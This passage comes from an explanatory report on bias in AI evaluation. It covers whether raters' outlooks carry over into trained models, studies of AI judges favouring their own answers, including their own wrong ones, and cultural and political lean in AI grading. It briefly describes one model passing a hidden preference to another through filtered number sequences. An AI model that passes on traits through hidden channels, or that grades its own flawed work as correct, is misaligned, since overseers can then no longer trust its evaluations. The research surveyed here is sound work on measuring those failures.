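Optimisation could enlarge the effect of raters' identity. If identity changed an even split between two answers to 55–45, the earlier calculation for a shared lean would predict a split of about 88–12 after training. The models that Ali and colleagues trained on men's and women's ratings differed by much less, 0.035 on toxicity. Their experiment used a different measure and a fairly small dataset, so it doesn't settle what would happen in a large commercial model.

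### Traits passing through neutral topics

Removing political and moral questions from the training data would not prevent the problem if raters' outlooks also affected their choices between, say, two recipes, and the model learned the outlook from those choices.

AI models can also pass preferences to each other through data that seems unrelated to those preferences. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a preference for owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything meaningful. A second model trained on the numbers still picked up the preference. But a human rater who chooses between two existing answers conveys much less information than a model that writes the training data.

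A small informal experiment used PRISM to test whether human raters' opinions carry over to a model trained on their preferences. It trained four copies of a model with half a billion parameters, each on about 600 comparisons from raters in one country: the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico. The comparisons came only from conversations that weren't set up to discuss values or controversies. Each copy then answered international survey questions. All four were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, and none showed the reliable advantage in matching its own country that would be expected if raters' opinions had carried over.

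The copy trained on American choices used slightly more colons, and the British one used slightly more question marks. But a classifier given 22 features of their writing could tell the two apart only 52.7% of the time, which is no better than guessing given the variation between test runs. The experiment had no second copy trained on American data, which would have shown whether two runs normally differ by that much.

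The model may have been too small, or the comparisons too few, to reveal an effect. The raters in the four countries may also have preferred much the same answers in ordinary conversation, in which case there was no difference to pass on. A stronger test would group raters by belief, train larger models on their choices on neutral topics, and include two random groups for comparison. It should also train some models on contested topics, to confirm that the method can detect a transfer when there is one.

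There is slightly more evidence that raters' views carry over into automated systems when the material is contested. Sap and colleagues compared their raters with Perspective API, a widely used commercial system that scores toxicity. On posts prejudiced against Black people, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of people low in racist beliefs. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the researchers call the comparison a pilot. Even a firm result wouldn't show that the system had learned this pattern from the people who rated its training data.

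### Demographics as a proxy for belief

The evidence so far suggests that age, gender, race and education are poor proxies for a person's worldview, at least among US raters. They are still worth recording because they can show whether a workforce comes mostly from one part of society and which groups' ratings need a closer look. But balancing a panel by gender and age does not guarantee that its members hold a balanced range of beliefs.

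Raters' task-related beliefs seem to be more informative than their demographics. Sap and colleagues found that racist beliefs explained about ten times as much of the variation in racism ratings as gender did. Maurer and colleagues also report a strong role for raters' attitudes, although the patterns varied considerably between datasets. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study of sexism labels in which task-related attitudes mattered more than demographics.

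Asking about beliefs could also help separate legitimate differences from mistakes, which demographic data cannot do. In the elder-care case, a developer could ask raters whether children have a duty to look after their parents and who pays for a care home. If raters who prefer the care home differ from the others mainly on the first question, the disagreement is probably about values. If they differ mainly on the second, some raters may be misinformed.

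A correlation between raters' beliefs and their scores would not establish this. Sap and colleagues asked about attitudes after the ratings, so some raters may have adjusted their stated beliefs to fit the scores they had just given. A developer could instead tell a random half of the raters what the care home costs and see whether their preferences change. Those who change their minds were relying on a factual belief, so their original votes should not count as evidence of their values.

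Asking raters about their beliefs takes time, and some may not answer sensitive questions honestly. In a second study, with 173 raters, Sap and colleagues shortened the questionnaire to one question per attitude and again found that people with racist beliefs rated prejudiced posts as less racist. Knowing which beliefs to ask about is harder. A developer can prepare questions about racism or filial duty, but would probably never think to ask about a geographical fact such as whether Reno is west of Los Angeles.

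## Whether AI judges favour themselves or recognise quality

AI judges often grade text that they wrote or could have written, and researchers have repeatedly found that they give it high marks. One explanation is self-preference, in which a judge overrates its own text because the text is familiar. The other is that capable models write good answers and recognise their quality.

AI judges that reward familiarity could mark down a well-reasoned answer because it starts from premises they have rarely encountered. If judges reward quality instead, one that rates its own work highly may still be fair to unfamiliar work.

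### What a raw gap leaves open

In the usual test, researchers show a judge a question and two unsigned answers, one of them its own, and ask which is better. Many judges tend to favour the answer in a particular position, so researchers ask again with the order reversed and combine the verdicts. They then calculate how often the judge chose its own answer.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, show why that figure is ambiguous. In their version of the Bradley-Terry model,

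chance that the judge picks its own answer = 1/(1 + e^−(δ + b))

where δ is how much better its answer really is and b is its bias towards itself. Suppose a judge picks its own answer 73% of the time, which means that δ + b is about 1. Its answers could be one point better with no bias (δ = 1, b = 0), or no better with a bias of one point. They could even be one point worse, with a bias of two. More comparisons would measure the 73% more precisely but would never separate δ from b. Researchers need an outside estimate of quality, or a comparison in which quality cancels out.

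### Early evidence of self-recognition

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, then each compared its own summaries with those written by the other models and by humans. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time.

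Each model also tended to prefer its own summaries, and quality alone can't explain the pattern. If GPT-4 were right to pick its own summary over GPT-3.5's 60% of the time, an equally fair GPT-3.5 should pick its own only 40% of the time. The two figures should add up to 100%, but for every pair of models they came to more. On at least some articles, both models preferred themselves, and they couldn't both be right. (Neither model had to recognise its own text for this to happen. Two models with different tastes, each writing the kind of summary it likes, would produce the same result.)

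To test the effect of self-recognition, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly in line with it. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition and self-preference. The researchers also labelled the summaries with their sources, sometimes falsely. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, but the labels had no clear effect on the other set.

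Panickssery and colleagues presented this as initial evidence that recognition causes self-preference. They acknowledged that they hadn't controlled for the quality of the summaries, so they couldn't say how much of the preference was undeserved.

### Judges and predictable text

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) used human votes as an outside estimate of quality. The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers but only 42.5% of the votes for a rival's. The researchers used the difference, 0.52, as their measure of self-preference, and GPT-4's was the highest of eight models.

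A large difference can arise without any bias. Suppose GPT-4 wrote the better answer in 90% of pairs, and that people and GPT-4 each identify the better answer 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. GPT-4 would then agree with 89% of people's votes for its own answers and 50% of their votes for its rivals' answers, a difference of 0.39. When a model usually writes the better answer, votes against it are more likely to be mistakes, so even a fair judge will often disagree with them. In the real data, GPT-4 picked itself in 89.9% of pairs and people picked it in 87.6%, a much smaller gap than one might expect from the 0.52 difference.

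The study's second finding matters more for worldview mismatch. Language models write by assigning probabilities to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Perplexity measures how badly a given text fits those predictions:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually appeared. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as though the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Unexpected text has a higher perplexity, and a model's own text usually has a low one.

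Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's choices in each group. Most of the judges favoured the more predictable (lower-perplexity) answer, and several did so more strongly than people. For most judges, the pattern was about the same when another model had written both answers. This suggests that judges favour their own text because it is predictable, and would favour equally predictable text from another source just as much.

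A judge could therefore mark down an argument from an outlook unfamiliar to it, whoever wrote the argument. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that text with high perplexity may come from subjects the judge doesn't fully understand. They propose combining several judges and giving each one less weight on text it finds especially predictable.

But a text can also be hard to predict because of things such as clumsy grammar, unusual names or odd formatting. And a single foreign premise may barely change the perplexity of a whole answer. Suppose an answer contains 200 tokens, each with a probability of 1/4. If ten of them state a premise so unexpected that their probabilities fall to 1/100, perplexity rises only from 4 to 4.7. A slightly unusual style that lowers every token's probability to 1/6 would raise perplexity to 6. The judges in this study may have been reacting mostly to style.

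The researchers also couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured self-preference, so they didn't test this explanation on it. They did find the pattern in several Llama models.

### Checking judges against other judges

Human votes are expensive, so Chen, Wang and colleagues used three other AI models to estimate quality. They measured self-preference as how often a judge picks its own answer minus how often the majority of the three models picks that answer.

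Comparing a model's verdicts with those of outside models can reverse the conclusion from a raw score. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time, while the three outside models picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. By that standard, Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 percentage points. A comparison with Llama alone, which picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, would suggest that Qwen slightly favoured itself.

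Smaller models seemed far more biased. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters picked its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than they deserved to win, compared with 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. But the small model may have been guessing. A judge that guesses at random picks its own answer half the time, so if its answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, it will appear to have a bias of 42 points.

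The outside judges are an imperfect standard. On 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, they chose the larger model's answer 66% of the time, and people chose it 63%. But they agreed with people on only 74 of the individual pairs, which gives a kappa of about 0.43. The outside judges may also share blind spots with the judge under test. If all four models mark down an unfamiliar premise, subtracting one score from another will hide the penalty.

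### What judges do with their own mistakes

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths problems, factual multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, which have answers that researchers can check without another judge. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of the same seven rival models.

Models that were better at a task were also better at judging answers to it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. The stronger models chose their own answers more often, and were usually right to. In maths, when only one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B picked its own, it was right 96.6% of the time.

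The judge did much worse on the problems it had got wrong. When its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on factual questions. A judge that seldom makes mistakes can miss most of them and still be right nearly every time it picks itself. Suppose exactly one answer is right in each of 100 pairs, and the judge's own answer is the right one in 95. If it picks itself in 90 of those 95 pairs and in four of the other five, it is right in 90 of the 94 cases where it picks itself, or 96%.

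A judge can favour its own answer without recognising its own writing. A model that makes a wrong assumption while solving a problem may make it again while grading, and so accept its own answer and reject the correct one. A person who wrongly believes that Los Angeles is west of Reno would make the same kind of mistake when grading a geography question. Neither self-favouring nor recognising quality describes this case well, because the judge is trying to assess quality but a false belief misleads it.

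Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. That would help if the reasoning exposed the false assumption behind the wrong answer.

### Replacing the judge's mistake with another model's

Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one. It might be favouring itself, or it might have picked any wrong answer to that question. To tell which, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, keep the question and the correct answer but replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge favours the replacement just as strongly, its own authorship made no difference, so they count as self-preference only how much more strongly it favours its own answer than the replacement.

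The researchers applied this baseline to four earlier sets of experiments, covering 37,448 evaluation pairs. The table shows some of their results. The third column shows the average probability the judge gave to its own losing answer, and the fourth shows how much higher that was than the probability it gave to other models' losing answers.

| Judge | Task | Own losing answer | Excess, in points |
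|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Factual questions | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Maths | 30.6% | −5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | General requests | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 |

The smallest Qwen model gave every losing answer about half its vote, so it does seem to have been guessing. GPT-4 was harder on its own losing summaries than on other models', which weakens the early evidence. (The replacement summaries came from newer models, though, and may have been better than GPT-4's even when they also lost.)

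According to the abstract of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 51% of earlier examples remain statistically significant under the new baseline, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass". This seems to mean that the surviving examples account for nearly all the self-preference, but the body of the final paper attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' general difficulty with the questions, leaving only 10.4% above the baseline. The detailed results fit the explanation in the body, because most judges lost more than 60% of their apparent self-preference under the new baseline. The conference's plain-language summary of the paper also attributes most of the reported effect to poor judging.

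The 10.4% average hides large differences between judges, because negative results offset positive ones. Qwen2.5-72B kept about a third of its apparent self-preference on both maths and factual questions. Developers are more likely to use a capable model like this one as a judge than the small models that were guessing.

Roytburg and colleagues describe the part their baseline removes as evaluator uncertainty, and they found that judges were about equally uncertain whether or not the losing answer was their own. But the baseline would also remove confident errors. A judge that believes a falsehood will favour any answer that repeats it, including another model's. The substitution would correctly show that authorship made no difference, but the judge would still be systematically wrong. Some of the most important errors for worldview mismatch may therefore be in the 89.6% that the baseline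 removes.

A false belief could also inflate the excess. The replacement answer may be wrong in a different way, and a judge would find its own mistake more convincing than one it doesn't share. To check this, the researchers used only replacements that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over maths, programming and factual questions, the excess fell from 12.8 points to 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B, hardly changed for Qwen2.5-32B, and rose from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama-3.3-70B. Shared beliefs may explain part of the excess for some judges, but not all of it.

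The benefit of step-by-step reasoning also looks less certain under this baseline. Reasoning first reduced Llama-3.3-70B's excess on factual questions from 23.3 points to 9.7, but it raised Qwen2.5-14B's excess in maths from −2.8 points to 18.4. A judge that reasons first might notice its mistake, or it might repeat the same mistaken steps and reach the same conclusion.

### Pairs of equal quality

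In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to match answers on quality before testing judges for self-preference. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two outside AI judges scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points.

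Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. The researchers counted a model as preferring its own answer only if it picked that answer in both presentation orders. For comparison, they measured how often it picked a designated answer in both orders when other models had written both answers. Its self-preference is the difference between these two rates.

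Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. At one extreme, Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked itself 74.1% of the time and the designated answer 43.4% of the time, a difference of 30.7 points. At the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked itself 19.3% of the time and the designated answer 42.2% of the time.

The nine models that favoured other models' answers count against the idea that judges simply reward familiar text. A model's own answers should be among the most predictable text it reads, yet these models rated them lower. Developers may have trained some models to be modest or critical, though the study didn't test this.

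A model with a score near zero isn't necessarily a fair judge, either. Llama-3.2-3B picked its own answer in both orders in 0.7% of pairs and the designated answer equally rarely, so it was neutral only because its verdicts almost always changed when the order did.

The weakest point in the design is the definition of equal quality. The two outside judges differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the gap the researchers allowed between "equal" answers. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. These were deliberately hard cases, but some pairs treated as equal probably weren't, and a judge that detected the difference would appear biased.

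Yang and colleagues also had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then take the majority of the five choices. This reduced the bias of the most biased models by 31.5% on average. Judging each criterion separately presumably keeps one attractive feature, such as a familiar layout, from determining the whole verdict.

### Favouring related models

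A developer can avoid the most obvious form of self-preference by choosing a judge that didn't write any of the answers. But many developers train new models on text written by existing ones. If a model learned from GPT-4's text, its answers may resemble GPT-4's, and GPT-4 may favour them as a judge.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI judges favour "student" models trained on data written by the judge or a related model. The judge and the model that wrote the data were the same, one had learned from the other, or both belonged to the same family. Across several models and benchmarks, judges favoured the related students. The bias was stronger for smaller students and on certain types of question, and it was especially hard to detect on subjective questions.

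Such a bias would be easy to overlook, because readers cannot tell from an answer which model wrote the training data. It could also spread the teacher model's outlook. If a student model learns its teacher's assumptions along with its style, a judge from the teacher's family may reward both because they resemble its own, and readers may mistake the good score for independent approval.

It is less clear how far this favouritism extends beyond students. Some of the replacement answers that Roytburg and colleagues used came from models in the judge's own family. If the judges had strongly favoured those models, leaving them out should have changed the average result noticeably, but it moved by only about 0.3 percentage points. However, sharing a developer doesn't necessarily mean that one model learned from the other's text.

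### Hiding the author

If judges favour their own outputs because they recognise their own style, disguising that style should reduce the preference. Mahbub and Feng (2026) found in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced both self-recognition and self-preference.

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* takes part of its evidence from a reading-comprehension test with right and wrong answers. The figures below show how often three judges chose correctly before and after the researchers replaced two words.

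| Judge | Original wording | Two words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |

Changing two words shouldn't affect which answer is correct, so an improvement of three to seven points suggests that wording had influenced the judges' verdicts. But they still chose wrongly about two-thirds of the time.

Self-preference came back when Mahbub and Feng disguised the two answers more thoroughly by removing most of the differences in style between them. They conclude that judges can recognise and prefer their own text at many levels of meaning.

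One possible explanation is that when the answers don't differ in style, a judge relies more on what they claim, and it still rates its own claim as correct. Rewording can't hide that claim without changing the answer. Roytburg and colleagues' results on the same reading test are consistent with this. Two of the three other judges they tested favoured their own wrong answers no more than they favoured other models' wrong answers.

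Style seems to matter more on open-ended requests. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style, the measured self-preference of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and the 70-billion-parameter version's fell from 3.3 to 1.4.

### How much is bias

Capable judges mostly prefer their own answers because those answers are better, at least on questions with checkable answers. Much of the apparent bias in weak judges comes from guessing. After researchers account for answer quality and guessing, some strong judges still score their own wrong answers about 20 points higher than other models' wrong answers, while other judges score their own the same or lower. The equal-quality experiment found a similar spread, from 23 points against a judge's own text to 31 points in favour of it. Developers therefore can't apply one standard correction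 to every AI judge and would have to measure each model's bias on each task.

Even the firmest of these results is about authorship, and a judge that favours its own text does not necessarily penalise arguments from premises it does not share. It could prefer its own phrasing and still grade an argument from filial duty fairly. Another judge could be indifferent to authorship but mark down every argument that starts from a premise it rejects.

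The perplexity result makes it plausible that judges penalise unfamiliar reasoning, but it doesn't separate unfamiliar premises from unfamiliar wording. Lee and colleagues' experiment with swapped reference answers gives more direct evidence, because their judges overrode instructions that conflicted with what they had learned. However, that experiment concerned false answers to factual questions, whereas an argument can be well reasoned even if the grader rejects its premises.

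### Separating the premise from the author

A direct test would vary the premise and the author independently. Models can argue for positions they don't endorse, so researchers could ask a judge to write one argument from a premise it accepts and another from a premise it rejects. A different author would write a matching pair. The judge would then score the reasoning in all four, with instructions to take the premises as given. The scores might look like this invented example:

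| Author | Premise the judge accepts | Premise the judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 8 | 6 |
| Someone else | 7.5 | 5.5 |

This judge adds half a point to its own text, regardless of the premise, and deducts two points from any text whose premise it rejects, regardless of who wrote it. An ordinary test of self-preference would detect the half-point bonus but not the two-point penalty.

The two-point gap might still be fair if the arguments from the rejected premise were worse. Researchers could deal with this by using a second judge with the opposite outlook. In the elder-care case, judge 1 might accept that children owe their parents care (premise A), while judge 2 accepts that adults owe their parents no special sacrifice (premise B). Both would score the same arguments. If each judge takes d points off for the premise it rejects, then

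d = [(judge 1's score for A − its score for B) + (judge 2's score for B − its score for A)] / 2.

Any real difference in quality between the arguments raises one bracket and lowers the other by the same amount, so it cancels out. If judge 1 gives A an 8 and B a 5, and judge 2 gives B a 7 and A a 6, the penalty is (3 + 1)/2 = 2 points. If the two judges have different penalties, the formula gives their average.

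The researchers would also need to measure the perplexity of each argument, because a foreign premise is likely to make the text less predictable and the judge might be reacting to that alone. They could write several versions of each argument, in plain and unusual language, and compare arguments that are equally predictable but start from different premises. The penalty should disappear if predictability explains it and remain if the judge is responding to the premise itself.

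Finally, half of the arguments should contain a planted error, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow. If a judge catches the error only when it rejects the premise, it is checking unfamiliar arguments more carefully, as Mahoney's reviewers did with the impossible sample. If it takes the same two points off both sound and flawed arguments, it is penalising the premise without checking the reasoning any more closely.

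## How AI judges score answers from unfamiliar cultures and outlooks

Studies of culturally and politically contested material come closest to testing whether AI judges penalise premises they don't share. Most compare a judge's scores with scores from people of different backgrounds. If the judge's scores match one group's much better than another's, models trained on them could learn that group's outlook.

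### Pictures that divide two groups of raters

Convenience-store food has a poor reputation in the United States, while people in mainland China often consider it fresh and reliable. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, built a test around differences like this. They generated 626 pictures of food, fashion and architecture, matched each American subject with a Chinese counterpart, and asked graders the same question about both, with answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

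Five American and five Chinese raters, all familiar with both cultures, scored the pictures. Agreement within each group was high (0.86 and 0.74 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement). The correlation between the two groups' scores was −0.12, so pictures that one group liked tended to score slightly lower with the other. Both groups could tell which culture a picture came from, so they disagreed about its merits rather than what it showed.

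Six AI judges then scored the same pictures. Three came from US developers (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three from Chinese developers (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash). The table shows how far their scores were from each group's, averaged over ten versions of the instructions.

| Pictures | Distance from American raters | Distance from Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
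| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |
| All | 1.37 | 1.03 |

Lee, Sharma and colleagues describe two failures in AI judges. The calibration failure is that judges rarely use the bottom of the scale. American raters gave 213 pictures an average score of 2 or less, but the judges scored those pictures that low only 10 to 24% of the time. The orientation failure is that judges default to one culture's norms, which in this test were the Chinese raters'.

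The judges' country of origin made little difference. Even the US-developed judges were closer to the Chinese raters on Chinese pictures (1.00 against 1.74), and the two sets of judges differed by only about 0.10 points.

### Cultural lean or leniency

Leniency alone could produce much of the apparent lean. Judging by the averages, each group rated pictures from its own culture more generously than the other group did. A judge that gave every picture a 4 would therefore tend to match American raters on American pictures and Chinese raters on Chinese ones, as in the table. It would seem to favour the Chinese raters overall because the two groups disagreed more about the Chinese pictures (by 2.16 points on average, against 1.38). The researchers acknowledge that the direction of the lean depends on which group rated the selected pictures more generously.

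One result suggests that there is more to it. Every judge's scores also correlated better with the Chinese raters' scores, and adding a point to every score would not change a correlation. (Refusing to give low scores could, because it hides differences among the pictures that Americans disliked.)

Telling the judges to answer as a typical American moved their scores for Chinese pictures towards the American raters' scores, but only Llama 4 Scout's scores passed the halfway point between the groups. The researchers take the remaining gap as evidence of an orientation failure. But under the most effective American persona, the judges gave low scores to only 22 to 27% of the pictures that Americans had scored at 2 or below, so they were still too lenient for the experiment to separate the two failures.

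Showing the judges examples didn't help either. After seeing five pictures with human scores, one for each point on the scale, they gave Chinese pictures more 5s and no more low scores than before. The results were nearly the same whether the example scores came from American or Chinese raters.

A better test would include Chinese pictures that Chinese raters dislike and Americans like. A lenient judge would agree with the Americans about these pictures, while a judge with Chinese tastes would agree with the Chinese raters. The test also needs more raters, since five people aged 24 to 30 can't represent a country. The same pattern appeared in a check with 60 real photographs, but it was weaker than with the generated pictures.

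### What judges notice and what they value

A grader might give a convenience-store meal a low score because she doesn't know that the food is fresh, or because she knows this but cares more about how it looks. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations, using "perception" for what a judge detects and "prioritisation" for how much weight the judge gives it.

They first had 21 AI judges choose the better answer in 50,013 pairs. Each judge then compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and factual accuracy, considering one attribute at a time and seeing the answers in both orders. Finally, the researchers estimated how much weight each judge gave each attribute by finding the weights that best predicted its overall choices:

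chance of choosing A = 1/(1 + e^−(c + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …))

Here d is the judge's comparison on one attribute, w is the weight of that attribute, and c is any remaining tendency to choose A.

Suppose answer A in the elder-care case says more about duty to parents, and answer B says more about the daughter's independence. For each attribute, d is 1 if the judge rates A higher, −1 if it rates B higher, and 0 if it rates them equally. In this invented example, c is 0.

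| Judge | Duty (d) | Independence (d) | Weight on duty | Weight on independence | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 73% |
| Ben | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Cal | 0 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 38% |

Ben and Cal both tend to choose B. Ben noticed the argument about duty but gave it little weight, so his values differ from Ann's. Cal has Ann's values but missed the argument. Pointing out the argument would raise Cal's chance of choosing A to 73% but leave Ben's unchanged.

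In the real data, judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. Some pairs of judges agreed on every attribute the researchers could compare, at least 20 in each case, but chose different winners 14.5% of the time. Each judge's estimated attribute weights were stable across different halves of the data but varied between judges. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

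These results suggest that AI judges mostly detect the same attributes but weigh them differently. However, agreement on some of the most influential attributes was much weaker than the average. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, and on which had the more correct final answer 66.0% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. These disagreements may not all come from different beliefs, because a judge might rate an answer as more accurate when it already prefers that answer. The overall agreement rate is also probably too high, because the researchers excluded comparisons in which a judge's choice changed with the order of the answers.

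Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and learned new weights for them from existing preference labels and benchmark answers. This raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0% on new pairs. Reweighting can correct a judge's priorities, but not its factual errors. If a judge wrongly places Los Angeles west of Reno, giving accuracy more weight will make it favour the wrong answer more strongly.

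The pairs came from general collections of chat, summaries and similar tasks, so judges may miss more when the material is culturally unfamiliar. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a study in which AI judges agreed less with people on answers containing culturally specific details. It also warns that a judge can be fluent in a language without knowing the culture. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors in long answers, compares judges' verdicts with the exact passages people marked as wrong. Unlike an overall score, this comparison could show whether a judge noticed an error.

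### Answers on which people split

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined why raters disagree about chatbot answers. (Xu and colleagues cite this analysis for the small share of disagreement due purely to labelling errors.) They found conflicting preferences in 39% of the answer pairs in one dataset, MultiPref, and 24% in another, HelpSteer2. They read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. The table shows the most common causes that appeared in both datasets.

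| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disagreements aren't mistakes, but few seem to come from different worldviews. Preferring a short answer about necklaces to a long one is a matter of taste in writing, and people who differ on it may hold the same beliefs about the world.

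The researchers also gave the pairs to an AI judge that could declare a tie. In MultiPref, it chose a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that divided raters and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. In HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%. Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would call the divisive pairs ties, but that depends on the judge's role. A judge that reports one opinion can reasonably choose a winner, as individual raters did. That opinion becomes misleading when a developer treats it as a consensus.

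The judge's choices also leaned in consistent directions, which is a stronger reason for concern. When raters disagreed about whether a chatbot should have refused a request, the judge preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. When a request was unclear, the judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to answers that asked what the user meant. A developer who trained a model on these scores would teach it to guess rather than ask, although many users might prefer to be asked.

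In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests and compared the average ratings with scores from language models, reward models and AI judges. The scores correlated substantially less with the human averages on the answers that most divided people and on answers of similar quality. The researchers conclude that current judges are poorly calibrated when several answers are good in different ways.

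A drop in correlation doesn't necessarily mean the judges made larger errors. Suppose the quality of a set of answers has a standard deviation of 1 point, and a judge's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The judge's scores will correlate with quality at 1/√(1² + 0.5²), or 0.89. If the researchers keep only answers whose quality has a standard deviation of 0.3, the same errors give a correlation of 0.3/√(0.3² + 0.5²), or 0.51. Answers that divide people can have the same problem, because an answer that half the raters love and half hate averages near the middle, so the averages vary little. A fairer standard would be how well one person's ratings predict the average of the other 24 on the same answers.

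*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes parts of the Artificial Hivemind paper, which claims that different AI models write strikingly similar text, but the results it re-examines don't concern judges.

### How the scoring question changes the bias

A judge's outlook can be hard to separate from the question it is answering. In *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations*, Han (2026) looked for uneven treatment in how models explain social situations. In one pair of answers, a model gave stereotypes about women as the reason people might think a woman lacked emotional control. For a man in the same situation, it pointed to his own anger and raised voice.

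Han wrote 32 sets of prompts about situations like this. Some prompts named the groups, some described each person's position instead, and some gave evidence for or against an explanation. Han then scored GPT-5.1's answers in three ways. Higher numbers in the table mean the model treated the two sides more differently.

| Scoring method | Groups named | Positions described | Evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
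| Older single score | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Score based on listed features | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Direct comparison of two answers | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

With the older score, the model seems most uneven when the prompt names the groups, but with the other two methods it seems least uneven when the groups are named. A developer could therefore draw opposite conclusions about what triggers the bias from the same answers, depending on the scoring method.

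People may not have a settled standard for this task either. A second reader reviewed 20 of the cases, and Han classed six as real disagreements about what the answers showed or how strongly they showed it. The study is a small prototype, so it shows only that the scoring method can matter this much.

Different judges can also interpret the same question very differently. In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had eight AI judges decide whether GPT-4o's answers to 100 everyday questions favoured a particular culture. Llama-70B rated 10% of the answers unbiased, GPT-5 73%, and GLM4 99%. A judge could rate an answer that suggests roast chicken for a family dinner as Western-biased or unbiased, depending on how broadly it defines bias.

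### Grading political even-handedness

Developers also use AI judges to check whether their chatbots treat political views fairly. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of the two encyclopaedias, summarises research that places most leading models left of centre, with mixed evidence on Grok. A model that leans left when it writes doesn't necessarily lean left when it grades, so developers need to test its grading separately.

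Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model gave both sides similar depth, engagement and evidence. It gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, itself 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The grader didn't rank a Claude model first, which is mild evidence against self-preference.

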